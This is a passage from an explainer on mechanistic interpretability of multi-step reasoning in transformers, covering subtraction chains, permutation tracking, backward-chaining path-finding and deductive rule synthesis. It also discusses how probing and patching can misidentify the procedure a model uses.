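| b = a − 6, equations in order | 13, 7, 9 | Match, right answer |
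| b = a − 6, equations reversed | 2, 19, 5, 9 | Mismatch, right answer |
| b = 20 − a, equations in order | 13, 10, 12 | Mismatch after the first value, wrong answer |

The model uses the same rule in every row, but the researcher could reach a different verdict from each. If the tests included only the first kind of problem, the model would appear to follow the reference tree. Adding the second kind would make it appear to follow another valid procedure, and only the third kind exposes the shortcut.

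As with the model that added without carrying, patching exposes the error only on some inputs. If the researcher replaces 13 with 5 in the first problem, both the reference tree and the running total predict 5 − 6 + 2 = 1. In the third problem, the reference tree predicts 20 − 5 + 2 = 17, while the running total predicts 5 + 20 + 2 = 27, which becomes 4.

Even on the full task, a model can mismatch the reference tree on reversed equations without using a shortcut. Given c = 2 + b, b = 20 − a and a = 9 + 4, it could keep a total and remember to flip the sign of every term in a. Its total would go from 2 to 22, then to 13 and 9. This method resembles the cumulative strategy that Hupkes and colleagues found in recurrent networks. It gives the right answer on every chain, but its intermediate values differ from those of the reference tree, as the running-total shortcut's do.

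For the model trained on ordered equations, the comparison would show a match even with subtracted variables. The researcher would need to test the model on shuffled equations to find out whether it uses the letters or always uses the latest result.

### Larger language models

Lin and colleagues also gave three-step problems to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B and told them to answer directly. They kept every intermediate result between 0 and 22, so the models didn't need modular arithmetic. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, regardless of the order of the equations. Even on nine-step chains without subtracted variables, it was more accurate than on three-step problems with two.

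The decline also appeared when the researchers rewrote the equations as word problems about apples. In forward order, GPT-4o got 94% right with no subtracted variables, 47% with one and 28% with two. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 98%, 79% and 35%.

These results are good evidence that subtracted variables make the problems harder, but weaker evidence that the models use a running total. Without modular arithmetic, a running total gives the right answer on a chain with one subtracted variable only if that variable is 0. A model that always used a running total would score far below the observed accuracies of 47% and 79%.

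Part of the decline may come from subtraction itself. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that open models subtract less accurately than they add, and that they often drop the minus sign when the result is negative. Lin and colleagues excluded negative results, which removes that error, but their chains with more subtracted variables also tend to contain more subtractions. A fairer comparison would use chains in which every later step is a subtraction, and vary only whether the variable comes before or after the minus sign.

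The four models date from 2024, and newer ones can do more in a single pass, as Ward and colleagues' estimate for GPT-5.5 suggests, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current frontier models.

A more recent test, *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), shows that the procedure is hard to identify even with two equations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 69% of 12,000 such problems correctly without written working, so it must have formed the intermediate value or found a way around it. In a separate test, probes of the model's activations just before it began to write out its working recovered both the sum and the difference of the two numbers in an equation, and did so better than stored copies of those numbers would allow. Because both results were readable, finding the correct intermediate value in the activations is weak evidence that the model has carried out that step.

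Other tasks also have steps that a model can safely skip on some inputs. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (Liang and Pan, 2026) studies a small transformer that produces a few internal "thought" vectors instead of written steps. Its task is to repeatedly multiply the current value by the next input and add 1, modulo 50. With two or three steps, the intermediate values appear in those vectors, but with four or more, usually only the last one or two do.

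Liang and Pan explain this by the arithmetic. Modulo 50, multiplying by 25 and adding 1 turns both 7 and 9 into 26, so it no longer matters which of them the model had. A model can therefore ignore some early inputs and still be right. If the modulus is prime, multiplying by anything except 0 keeps different values different, so the early inputs still matter. With prime moduli, the model's accuracy dropped and its intermediate values became hard or impossible to read.

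## Composing permutations by regrouping and by parity

Order matters when composing permutations, as it does in the subtraction chains, but a model can still choose how to group the permutations. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models to follow long series of permutations and then looked for the grouping inside the models. They found two procedures, neither of which goes through the permutations one at a time.

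### From a chain to a tree

A permutation is a rearrangement of a fixed set of objects. Composing two permutations means carrying out one after the other and treating the combined effect as a single permutation. Suppose we start with ABC and follow these instructions, the first three of which come from an example in the paper:

1. Swap positions 2 and 3, which gives ACB.
2. Move the last object to the front, which gives BAC.
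3. Swap positions 1 and 2, which gives ABC.
4. Move the last object to the front, which gives CAB.

Order matters here. Instruction 1 followed by instruction 3 turns ABC into CAB, but the reverse order turns it into BCA.

Working from left to right takes three compositions, and each needs the result of the one before. But composition is associative, so we can also combine the instructions in pairs. Instructions 1 and 2 together turn ABC into BAC, so they amount to swapping positions 1 and 2. Instructions 3 and 4 together turn ABC into CBA, so they amount to swapping positions 1 and 3. If we carry out these two swaps on ABC, we get BAC and then CAB, the same answer as before. In symbols,

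((*p*₁*p*₂)*p*₃)*p*₄ = (*p*₁*p*₂)(*p*₃*p*₄).

As with a sum of four numbers, the left side is a chain of depth 3 and the right side is a tree of depth 2. Each further layer doubles the number of permutations the tree can compose. For 100 permutations, the chain has depth 99, while a tree of depth 7 is enough because 2⁷ is 128.

### What parity leaves open

We can build any permutation from swaps of two objects. Its parity is whether the number of swaps is even or odd. Moving the last of three objects to the front takes two swaps, so it is even. The four instructions above are odd, even, odd and even, so their combined effect is even.

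Parity doesn't depend on the order of the permutations, so a model can find the parity of a long sequence in a few layers by counting the odd permutations and checking whether the count is even.

Parity rules out exactly half of the possible answers, because swapping the first two objects turns every even arrangement into an odd one and vice versa. Three objects have 6 arrangements, and even parity leaves ABC, BCA and CAB. Five objects have 120 arrangements, so parity leaves 60. A model that computed only the parity and picked at random from the remaining arrangements would be right 1 time in 3 with three objects and 1 time in 60 with five.

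### Four candidates and their signatures

Li and colleagues compared four procedures a transformer might use. A sequential model adds one permutation in each layer. A parallel model, in the paper's narrower sense, finds the answer in a fixed number of layers regardless of sequence length. An associative model combines neighbouring groups in each layer, doubling their size. A parity-associative model computes the parity in its early layers and finds the rest of the answer by regrouping.

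The fixed-depth procedure works for three objects because every arrangement of three is a rotation, with or without a swap afterwards. A swap reverses the direction in which later rotations count. A model can therefore give each rotation a plus or minus sign based on the parity of the swaps before it, then add up the signed rotations modulo 3. The signs flip much as they do in the subtraction chains. The paper's appendix mentions only the parity and a count of rotations, but an unsigned count would ignore the order of the operations. Order matters because rotating ABC and then swapping its first two positions gives ACB, while swapping first gives CBA.

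To tell the procedures apart, the researchers trained probes on the vector at each permutation's position to predict the arrangement after that permutation and the arrangement's parity. For a sequence of eight permutations, the idealized procedures predict the following.

| Procedure | Positions with a readable arrangement after 0, 1, 2 and 3 layers | Parity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Readable with the arrangement, or not at all |
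| Parallel | All 8 after a fixed number of layers | Readable everywhere within a fixed number of layers |
| Associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Readable with the arrangement, or not at all |
| Parity-associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | Readable everywhere after a few layers |

They also used a form of activation patching called prefix patching, with two sequences that differ only in their first permutation. While the model processed one sequence, they replaced its vectors at a chosen layer with those from the other sequence, at the first position, or the first two, and so on. They measured how far this moved the output towards the other sequence's answer, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (full restoration).

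In an associative model, position 2 holds the product of the first two permutations after one layer, and the final answer no longer uses the vector at position 1. A patch at that layer therefore has to reach position 2 to affect the answer. After two layers it has to reach position 4, and after three layers position 8. In a sequential model, the prefix that must be patched grows by only one position per layer.

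The parity-associative procedure predicts a different result for two sequences whose answers differ in parity. The parity reaches the last position in the early layers, so a shorter patch after those layers can restore the rest of the answer but not the parity. The model should then give an answer with the wrong parity.

### What the models learned

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for three objects and another million for five, and used 90% of each set for training. The models had to predict the arrangement after every permutation, without writing out any working. Most of the analysis concerns Pythia-160M, an open model with 160 million parameters and 12 layers, which they fine-tuned after its ordinary training on text. They also trained GPT-2 and other Pythia models of various sizes, some with more than 700 million parameters.

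A 12-layer model that did one composition per layer could handle only 13 permutations. It could handle more by composing several in each layer, but a lookup table for ten permutations of five objects would need 120¹⁰ entries, or about 6 × 10²⁰. So it isn't surprising that the researchers found no evidence of the sequential procedure. They also found no evidence of the parallel one, even though it would have worked for three objects.

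Some models matched the associative signature, and the others matched the parity-associative one. In both groups, the number of readable arrangements grew roughly exponentially with depth, and patches had to cover exponentially longer prefixes. Probing and patching always gave the same classification for a given model.

Several observations support the role of parity in the second group. Around layer 2, a probe for the full arrangement of three objects gave the correct one a probability of about 1/3, as expected if only the parity were available. Patches at intermediate layers produced answers with the wrong parity, as predicted. Some early attention heads also attended mainly to odd permutations. The highest-scoring head gave significantly more attention to odd permutations than to even ones at 90.1% of sequence lengths with three objects and 83.6% with five, compared with 3.3% and 5.9%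 for the highest-scoring head in the associative models.

With three objects, the models' vectors near the last layer form a triangular prism that encodes both the parity and the rest of the answer. One direction gives the parity, and two others separate the arrangements into three pairs, each with one even and one odd arrangement. The pairs differed between training runs. With five objects, the vectors form four clusters according to where one particular object ends up. These clusters don't distinguish all 60 arrangements that remain once the parity is known, so it is less clear how the model computes the rest of the answer than it is with three objects.

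Attention in associative models resembles a tree, with wider gaps between linked positions in later layers. The tree has extra and crossing links, and Li and colleagues suspect that it is several trees overlaid. That seems likely, since the model gives 100 answers and each has its own tree. For example, the answer after six permutations combines permutations 1 and 2 with permutations 3 to 6.

The researchers point out that a model using one of these procedures must show the corresponding signatures, but showing them doesn't prove that it uses the procedure. Their probes test for the arrangement after each permutation, which always depends on every instruction up to that point, but not for the combined effect of instructions 3 and 4 alone, which is the clearest sign of regrouping. A more direct test would replace those two instructions with another pair and patch in the new pair's vector.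 If the new pair had the same combined effect, the answer should stay the same, and if not, it should change predictably. Lin and colleagues used a similar test on sums.

### Sequences longer than the training data

Both kinds of model were accurate up to about 100 permutations, the length of their training sequences, and much less accurate beyond that. Li and colleagues compared the lengths at which accuracy first dropped below 98%. In associative models, accuracy on the parity and on the full arrangement dropped at the same length. In parity-associative models, the parity remained accurate at longer lengths than the full arrangement did. The associative models generally performed better on long sequences.

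Accuracy on parity can last much longer than accuracy on the exact state. In one training run in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (2026), state accuracy first fell below 98% at position 9, and parity accuracy at position 91. In another run, from a pretrained model, both first fell below 98% at position 8, and parity accuracy from there to position 100 was only 52.9%. So parity and state failing together doesn't by itself mean the model has learned a good associative procedure.

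The number of layers can't explain why the models fail soon after 100 permutations. If each layer doubled the length a model could handle, 12 layers would be enough for 4,096 permutations. The models seem to have learned a version of the procedure that works only near the training lengths.

Networks with the tree built in can do better. *Log-Depth Recurrent Language Modeling* (2026) describes one such design, the parallel scan, which combines neighbouring items up a balanced tree, stores the results, and reuses them on the way down to get an answer for every position. If the learned operation isn't associative, the answers depend on the shape of the tree. *Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix Scannable Models* (2025) tested a network built around a scan on permutations of five objects. Its error rate stayed low on sequences much longer than those in training, and it did better than a 12-layer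 GPT-2 and a 370-million-parameter Mamba, a type of recurrent model. This suggests that regrouping itself doesn't fail on longer inputs.

### Which procedure a model learns

Changing only the order of the training data can change which procedure a model learns. Across the models Li and colleagues trained, though, architecture and starting weights mattered most, and size made little difference. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two procedures, whether or not they had been pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the associative procedure if they had been pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

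The researchers could also steer which procedure a model learned. Models first trained to predict only the parity became parity-associative, even pretrained Pythia models that would otherwise have become associative. Models that started from random weights always became associative if they first learned to predict the next token in artificial documents where some permutations tended to appear together. Documents of uniformly random permutations had no such effect.

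Training on short sequences first didn't determine which procedure a model learned either. Of five GPT-2 models trained on sequences of 10, then 25, 50 and 100 permutations, two learned the associative procedure and three the parity-associative one. After the 25-permutation stage, all five were perfect at that length, so a test there would not have distinguished them, but only the associative models could handle 50.

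These proportions are less certain than the results for the models that the researchers probed and patched. To classify so many models, they checked each one after 10,000 training steps instead of waiting for the full signatures to appear, and looked at how accuracy on parity and on the full arrangement changed with length.

The wording of the task may also affect which procedure a model learns. In a version with instructions such as "swap positions 2 and 3", the pretrained Pythia showed the parity-associative signature, and the one trained from scratch seemed closer to the associative procedure. Pythia usually shows the reverse pattern on the symbolic task.

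### The two senses of "shortcut"

Regrouping works for many tasks besides permutations. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied automata, which have a finite set of states and a fixed rule for moving between them:

*q*ₜ = *δ*(*q*ₜ₋₁, *σ*ₜ).

Here *q*ₜ is the state after step *t*, *σ*ₜ is the input at that step, and *δ* is the rule. In the permutation task, the state is the current arrangement. Each input defines a function from each possible state to the next. A transformer can compose these functions in pairs without first computing the state they will apply to. Liu and colleagues proved that this lets a transformer simulate any such automaton with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length, and without an enormous lookup table.

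They call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input and it gives the right answer on every input of that length. Their shortcuts are therefore parallel procedures, not shortcuts in the ordinary sense.

For some automata, including parity and the arrangement of three objects, the depth doesn't have to grow. The proof breaks such automata down into counters and memory units, each of which a transformer can simulate in one layer. This decomposition doesn't work for five objects. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) explains that, under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track five objects over arbitrarily long inputs. Knowing the parity doesn't remove this difficulty, because the 60 even permutations of five objects form the smallest group for which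 the fixed-depth construction fails.

Liu and colleagues also trained GPT-2-like models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 training runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. Training was unstable, and the researchers don't claim that the models learned the solutions in their proofs.

Some of these models failed when the inputs differed from those in training. In the parity task, the model reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and predicts whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. Accuracy fell when 1s made up more or less than half of the inputs, the proportion used in training. It also fell sharply on longer sequences. Randomly shifting the position numbers during training helped with longer sequences but didn't solve the problem.

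Liu and colleagues suggest that the models count the 1s and then decide whether the count is even. In a random sequence of 100 inputs, the count is between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time. A model could learn which numbers in that range are even without learning whether 90 is even. Its method would then also be a shortcut in the ordinary sense, because it would fail on some inputs. If the model learned which numbers from 0 to 100 are even, the same method would be a valid parallel procedure for sequences of that length.

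Recurrent networks kept perfect accuracy in these tests, and so did a transformer that learned to write out each state and rely mostly on recent ones. But writing out the steps doesn't always make long sequences easy. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, ten models used written reasoning on five documents with 1,000 room swaps each. Three models solved all five, and five solved at most one. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned permutation tasks into code that sometimes prints the current values, and found that transformers still failed where some recurrent networks did well.

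### Comparison with a left-to-right tree

Suppose a researcher marks the left-to-right tree as the reference for the four instructions. Starting from ABC, its results are BAC, ABC and CAB. The associative procedure instead gets BAC for one pair, CBA for the other, and CAB for the whole sequence. This procedure gives the right answer for any four permutations, but CBA looks like a mistake because the objects are never in that order in the original sequence.

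The mismatch is much greater for longer sequences. For the final answer after 100 permutations, both trees have 99 compositions. In the associative procedure that Li and colleagues describe, only four of these produce a result that also appears in the left-to-right tree: the products of the first 2, 4, 36 and 100 permutations. Scoring node by node against the left-to-right tree would give a model that follows the associative procedure perfectly about 4%.

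A probe could also lead to the opposite mistake. Because the model has to predict the arrangement after every permutation, all 99 results of the left-to-right tree appear somewhere in its vectors. Someone who only checked whether these results were readable could report a perfect match. We could test whether the model uses them as the reference tree requires by patching the arrangement after permutation 99, which should change the final answer in a sequential model but not in an associative one. Li and colleagues did a related test by deleting the vectors just before the last position. In deeper layers, they could delete longer stretches without affecting the answer, which is evidence against the left-to-right tree.

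In a parity-associative model, parity and the rest of the answer together determine the arrangement, so the parity heuristic is a proper part of the procedure. Finding parity in the early layers could also mislead a researcher into thinking that the model was only using a shortcut, which would be true if the model did nothing else. Whether the whole procedure is valid depends on the part that computes the rest of the answer, which fails first on long sequences.

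Models may use another approach on ordinary text. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied stories about objects moving between boxes, using models with up to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that the models wait until the question names a box and then gather the relevant information at the last token, rather than updating the contents of every box as they read. In CodeLlama-13B, probes at that token could identify the contents of the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance was about 50%). For the contents of all the boxes, accuracy on objects mentioned in the story stayed below 30% (chance was about 12%). A reference tree that updated every box after every move would include many results that the model doesn't need for its answer.

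## Finding a path in a tree by working back from the goal

Like the models in the box stories, a small path-finding transformer starts from what the prompt asks for. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) traced the model's procedure layer by layer and concluded that it uses backward chaining, which means working back from the goal. On long paths it also relies on two other mechanisms, one of which is a shortcut.

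### The task

Each problem is a binary tree with 16 numbered nodes, in which no node has more than two children. (This tree is the data the model works on, not a reasoning tree.) The prompt lists the 15 edges, then names the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children), and then the root. The model has to write the path from the root to the goal, one node per forward pass. A smaller version with letters might look like this:

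E→F, E→G, C→D, C→E, A→B, A→C; goal F; root A

The correct output is C, E, F. The first node is the hardest, because A has two children and finding the one that leads to F requires looking further down the tree. *Deductive Logic in Language Models* points out that a model that works backwards has to find the whole path before it can write the first node.

A model could search forward from A, reaching B and C, then D and E, then F and G, while keeping track of which child of A each node came from. It could also work backwards from the goal, going from F to its parent E, then to C, then to A. A tree has only one path between any two nodes, so both procedures give the same output on every tree. We therefore can't tell from the output which direction the model searched.

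Working backwards from the goal is easier because each node has only one parent. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) makes the same point about path-star graphs, in which several arms extend from one centre. Even so, transformers given such a graph in the prompt failed to write the path from the centre to the end of an arm. So we can't assume that a model will learn to work backwards just because it's easier.

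Brinkmann and colleagues used a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters. They trained it on 150,000 trees, with the edges in shuffled order. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees. The training set contained only a tiny fraction of the possible trees, so memorization can't explain this accuracy.

### Climbing one level per layer

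In layer 1, the head joins the two ends of each edge. For E→F, it copies E to the position of F, which then holds both nodes. It also copies the goal to the last position. Linear probes confirm this (F1 on a scale of 100):

| What the probe predicts | Where it reads | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both ends of an edge | Upper node | 13 | 19 |
| Both ends of an edge | Lower node | 11 | 100 |
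| The goal | Positions in the written path | 3 | 100 |

The first row stays low because a position can read only earlier tokens, and the lower node comes after the upper one.

From layer 2 onwards, each head finds the edge whose lower node matches the node reached in the previous layer, and copies that edge's upper node to the last position. This moves the model one step up the tree. Brinkmann and colleagues call these deduction heads. In the example, the last position receives F in layer 1, E in layer 2, C in layer 3 and A in layer 4. The model then writes C, the node directly below the root, and repeats the process in the next forward pass to find E. Five of the six heads can act as deduction heads, so the model can move up five edges in one pass.

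### Testing the climb with causal scrubbing

Attention patterns fit this account, but they can mislead on their own. The researchers therefore used causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*. It treats a hypothesis about a network as a claim about which internal values we can exchange without changing the network's behaviour. The patching tests described so far mostly look for a predicted change in the answer, while causal scrubbing makes exchanges that should leave behaviour unchanged if the hypothesis is right.

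The head in layer *ℓ* should copy the node *ℓ* − 1 edges above the goal. In the example, the head in layer 3 should copy C, which is two edges above the goal, and nothing else about the tree should affect its output. We can test this by replacing the layer 3 output with the output from a different tree in which C is also two edges above the goal. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform as well as before. If the model instead searches forward from the root, its layer 3 output should depend on nodes near the root, and its performance should drop after the replacement.

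The researchers measured how much of the model's performance survives:

recovered performance = (loss after the exchange − loss of a random model) / (loss of the trained model − loss of a random model)

The loss is low when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. The random model gives equal probability to all 35 tokens in the vocabulary, so its loss is ln 35, or about 3.56. This baseline is easy to beat. A model that split its probability equally between the current node's two children would have a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the trained model's loss is close to 0, this guessing model would score (0.69 − 3.56) / (0 − 3.56), or about 81%, without finding the path.

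Recovery was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges, so guessing is unlikely to explain it. This is strong evidence for backward chaining on short paths. But a head that did nothing would also pass this test, so we should add an exchange that ought to change the answer. For example, if we insert B in place of E in layer 2, the model should climb from B to A and write B instead of C.

On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still behaved as the hypothesis predicts. Exchanges in the last two layers made the model choose wrong nodes with high confidence, so those heads must do something else when the goal is far away.

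### Storing stretches of the path

One tree in the paper's appendix has root 9 and goal 11. The path between them has nine edges:

9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11

The root's other child, 7, leads to a different leaf. To write 1, the model has to connect it to 11, which is eight edges below it. But five deduction heads starting at 11 get only as far as 15.

The model can work back further by using spare positions, which Brinkmann and colleagues call register tokens, as working memory. These positions hold either a separator, such as a comma, or a node that the model has already copied elsewhere. In layer 1, each spare position copies a node from the edge list. It then climbs the tree from that node while the last position climbs from the goal. In the last two layers, the last position adds the path segments that connect to its own, a step called path merging.

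By the end of layer 4, the last position has climbed this tree from 11 through 10 and 12 to 6. Suppose one spare position started at 6 and holds the stretch 6, 0, 15, 13, and another started at 13 and holds the stretch 13, 5, 1. The last position could then attach the first stretch in layer 5 and the second in layer 6, which would extend its path to 1.

The spare positions come before the goal in the prompt, so the model has to choose their starting nodes without using the goal. Each position usually starts from a particular node. One of them starts from node 6 in most trees, and switches to another node if 6 is a leaf or hasn't appeared yet. Many of the stored stretches must therefore be irrelevant to the path.

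A probe of the spare positions after layer 4 recovered the expected stretches with an F1 of 92.82. The researchers derived them from the attention patterns, so this mainly confirms that the positions kept what the heads had copied there. Activation patching gives better evidence that the model uses the stored stretches. When the researchers replaced the vectors at these positions with vectors from another tree, the output didn't change for paths of up to four edges, hardly changed for five, and changed substantially for longer paths. This is what we would expect if the model needs the stored stretches only when the deduction heads can't reach far enough.

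The patches didn't remove all of the model's ability to choose the right node, however, so it must also have another source of information.

### The check for leaves

The last two heads also favour children of the current node that have children of their own. Brinkmann and colleagues call this one-step lookahead. For every edge except those leaving the current node, the heads lower the child's score and raise the parent's. They also lower the scores of nodes already on the path.

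Suppose the model is at A in the lettered tree and each change is worth one point. C gains two points from the edges to D and E. It loses nothing, because the heads skip the edge from A to C. E gains two points and loses one, B stays at zero, and D, F and G each lose a point. The model would write C rather than B simply because B is a leaf.

The probe results match this description. A probe that predicts the current node's children has an F1 of 0 after layer 4, 48 after layer 5 and 98 after layer 6. A probe that predicts which of those children are leaves improves from 50 to 96 over the last two layers.

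This rule is a shortcut, because it doesn't help in the tree with root 9. Nodes 7 and 1 each have one child there, so both gain one point regardless of which one leads to 11.

But avoiding leaves is a very good shortcut on the longest paths. A path with 13 edges uses 14 of the 16 nodes, leaving only two. If those two branch off the path separately, both are leaves and the rule avoids them. The rule can fail only if one is a child of the other, because the wrong branch then starts with a node that isn't a leaf. So training on small trees rewards a rule that would be much less reliable on large ones.

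The researchers repeated the causal scrubbing test but left the last two heads' normal input from the edges and spare positions unchanged. This recovered most of the model's performance on paths of all lengths, which suggests that the account isn't missing a major source of information. However, it's a weak test of how the last two heads use that information, because they keep most of their normal input.

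### Which parts are valid

The climb from the goal is a valid procedure for paths of up to five edges. Path merging would be a valid parallel procedure if the stored stretches always filled the gap. However, their starting nodes depend mostly on position-specific tendencies rather than the shape of the tree, so the evidence doesn't guarantee that the model has stored the stretch it needs. When that stretch is missing, the leaf check helps the model guess.

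We can't tell from the 99.7% accuracy how often the model has to guess, or how often its guesses are right. The errors could help, because if they come from the leaf check, they should occur on long paths, at nodes where neither child is a leaf.

The analysis also covers only edge lists that start with the leaves and end at the root, although the training lists were shuffled. The order matters because a spare position can climb only along edges that appear before it. Brinkmann and colleagues report that a preliminary look at other orders suggested similar mechanisms with different spare positions.

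### What a probe for root-to-goal order would find

Suppose a researcher takes the path A, C, E, F as the reference and expects the model to find one node per layer, starting from the root. At the last position, the probe would meet the following values:

| Layer | Expected node | Node the model adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | C | E |
| 3 | E | C |
| 4 | F | A |

The model doesn't match the reference at any layer, but it isn't using a shortcut on this tree. If the reference tree records only which edges belong to the path, the model follows it in a different order. If it also includes partial results such as "A leads to E", the model follows an equivalent tree, computing "C leads to F" instead.

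Another probe, one that ignores the order of the nodes, could show a perfect match. The last position keeps the nodes it has already found, so this probe could recover the whole path there after layer 4. The researcher might then conclude that the model searched from root to goal.

Even a probe trained on distance from the root can fail to show whether the model works forward from the root or back from the goal, because relabeling turns one distance into the other, as in the Erin puzzle. If every path has three edges, a node one edge below the root is always two edges above the goal. Mixing paths of different lengths would break this correspondence.

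On long paths, the researcher would also have to check positions before the last one, because the model may store part of the path at a comma that comes before the goal in the prompt.

### Backward chaining in other models

Brinkmann and colleagues trained their model only on root-to-goal paths, so it learned to work backwards without seeing examples of backward steps. In *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) include backward steps in the training data. They prove that gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error, can teach a one-layer transformer to write paths in both directions. The model makes up for having only one layer by writing out every step.

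One head is enough to go from the goal to the root. It compares the current node with the lower end of every edge and copies the edge that matches. In the construction behind the proof, the matching edge gets a score of *α* and everything else gets 0. If the tree has 30 edges and the prompt adds one position each for the root and the goal, the attention weight on the correct edge at the first step is

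*e^α* / (*e^α* + 31).

This is 0.83 for *α* = 5 and 0.999 for *α* = 10. The proof shows that training keeps increasing the match's score while the other scores stay small, so the head becomes an almost exact lookup.

The model solves the root-to-goal task in two stages, using two heads. On the lettered tree, it first writes the backward steps F–E, E–C and C–A, then the forward steps A–C, C–E and E–F. One head finds the next edge, while the other tracks the stage and switches direction when the model reaches the root. In the second stage, the model looks up the backward steps to choose each child. Someone who read only the last three steps might mistake this for a forward search. We could test whether the model relies on the backward steps by altering one in the text and seeing whether the forward path changes with it.

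The proof assumes a simplified transformer without the small network that normally follows attention. It also assumes that the vectors for different nodes are at right angles, and that every training tree is perfectly balanced. Given enough training, the result extends to trees of other shapes, and in the experiments the error on 1,024 varied test trees fell to about 0. This is strong evidence that transformers can learn backward chaining, but not that they would use it without being trained to, because the training labels put the backward steps first.

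Models trained on ordinary text also show evidence of backward chaining. *A Implies B* (2024) studies how Mistral-7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B solve short logic problems. In one problem, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". A is true, B is false and D is true, and the model must find the truth value of C. After seeing a few solved examples, it has to write a short proof that starts with the relevant fact, "A is true". The study examines the model just before it writes "A".

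In the 9-billion-parameter model, four groups of heads do most of the work:

- Rule-locating heads use the question to find the rule that ends in C. One of them gives more than 85% of its attention to that rule's conclusion.
- Rule-moving heads carry this information to the last position.
- Fact-processing heads attend to the relevant facts.
- Decision heads attend to the correct first word of the proof, A.

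Backward chaining follows this order, from the question to a rule and then to the facts. To test the roles of the four groups of heads, the researchers compared each problem with a version that asks about E, for which the proof should start with D. They left 13 heads at their normal values from the question onwards and gave all the other heads their values from the changed problem. The model kept 94% of its usual preference for the correct word. Removing any one of the four groups from these 13 heads reduced this to 17% or less.

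This is good causal evidence for backward order within a single rule application. But these problems don't require a chain of rules, so they can't show whether the model would continue backwards through several steps. The models also make mistakes. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote a correct proof for about 83% of the "or" problems, and Mistral for about 70%.

The study also describes the models as lazy, meaning that they do little with the rules and facts until they see the question. The evidence for this is weaker. Changing the question doesn't affect anything before it, so if the model had already worked out that C is true while reading the facts, that result would be present in both versions, and exchanging values between them wouldn't reveal it. A separate test, in which the researchers swapped the positions of the two rules, suggests that the model goes back to the rules after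 reading the question, but it could still have drawn some conclusions earlier.

Three-layer transformers trained on this task were nearly perfect and did work ahead. A linear probe could already read part of the answer after the second layer. The spare positions in the path-finding model also start work before information about the question can reach them. Training on one narrow task may encourage this, since the kind of intermediate result needed is predictable.

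### Forward chaining and combined rules

*The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (Vompa and Tammet, 2026) found signs of forward chaining. The model is given some facts and Horn clauses, which are rules with one or more conditions and a single conclusion, such as "A and B imply C". It has to decide whether a statement follows from them.

They compared forward chaining with rule synthesis, which combines rules before applying them to a fact, like the alternative tree in the Erin puzzle. Suppose the fact is A, the rules are A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E, and the question is whether E follows. Forward chaining derives B, C, D and E in turn, so it needs four layers if each layer takes one step. Rule synthesis first forms A→C, B→D and C→E, then forms A→E and applies it to A. It needs only two rounds of combining because the number of steps each rule covers doubles each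 round, as in the permutation task.

Forward chaining establishes that B, C and D are true, while rule synthesis can reach E without doing so. Vompa and Tammet therefore used a linear probe to look for information about which statements in a problem are provable. They found more of it as they increased the number of layers from 8 to 128. The probe covered all the statements, including ones that might not matter for the question. Working backwards from the question would not require determining whether irrelevant statements are provable, so this result favours forward chaining.

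This interpretation is less certain because Vompa and Tammet also trained the models to write out forward-chaining steps. The direct answers and the written steps use the same internal vectors for the problem, so the probe may be reading information that the model computed for the written steps and doesn't need for the direct answer. By training on forward chaining, the researchers also supplied a direction, as in the proof by Yang and colleagues.

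Another probe suggests that one model may use both procedures. Vompa and Tammet looked at how early the correct answer became readable in an 8-layer model:

| Conditions per rule | Layers needed for *δ* steps | Layers needed for six steps | Procedure it fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About log₂ *δ*, rounded up | 3 | Rule synthesis |
| 3 | About *δ* | 6 | Forward chaining |

The difference is plausibly due to the number of conditions in the combined rules. Combining rules with one condition gives another rule with one condition. But if a rule has three conditions and each depends on another rule with three conditions, the combined rule can have nine. Combining nine-condition rules in the same way can produce a rule with 81, so rule synthesis quickly becomes impractical.

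This is weaker evidence than the causal tests on the path-finding model, and Vompa and Tammet describe their account as an interpretation. Patching could help test it. If the model chains forward, changing its internal value for B from true to false should stop it from deriving C, D and E, but the change should have no effect if the model has already formed A→E.

The accuracy results don't fit either idealized procedure well. On problems with a hierarchical structure and at most six steps, forward chaining should need about six layers, but the researchers had to scale the models up to 128 layers for direct answers to match written reasoning. In two layers, forward chaining should cover two steps and rule synthesis four, but two-layer models of two different widths averaged 85% accuracy on random six-step problems with one condition per rule, where guessing would give about 50%. The models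 may combine the procedures, or they may rely partly on features of the problem that correlate with the answer.

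## SimpleLogic and statistical cues that replace deduction

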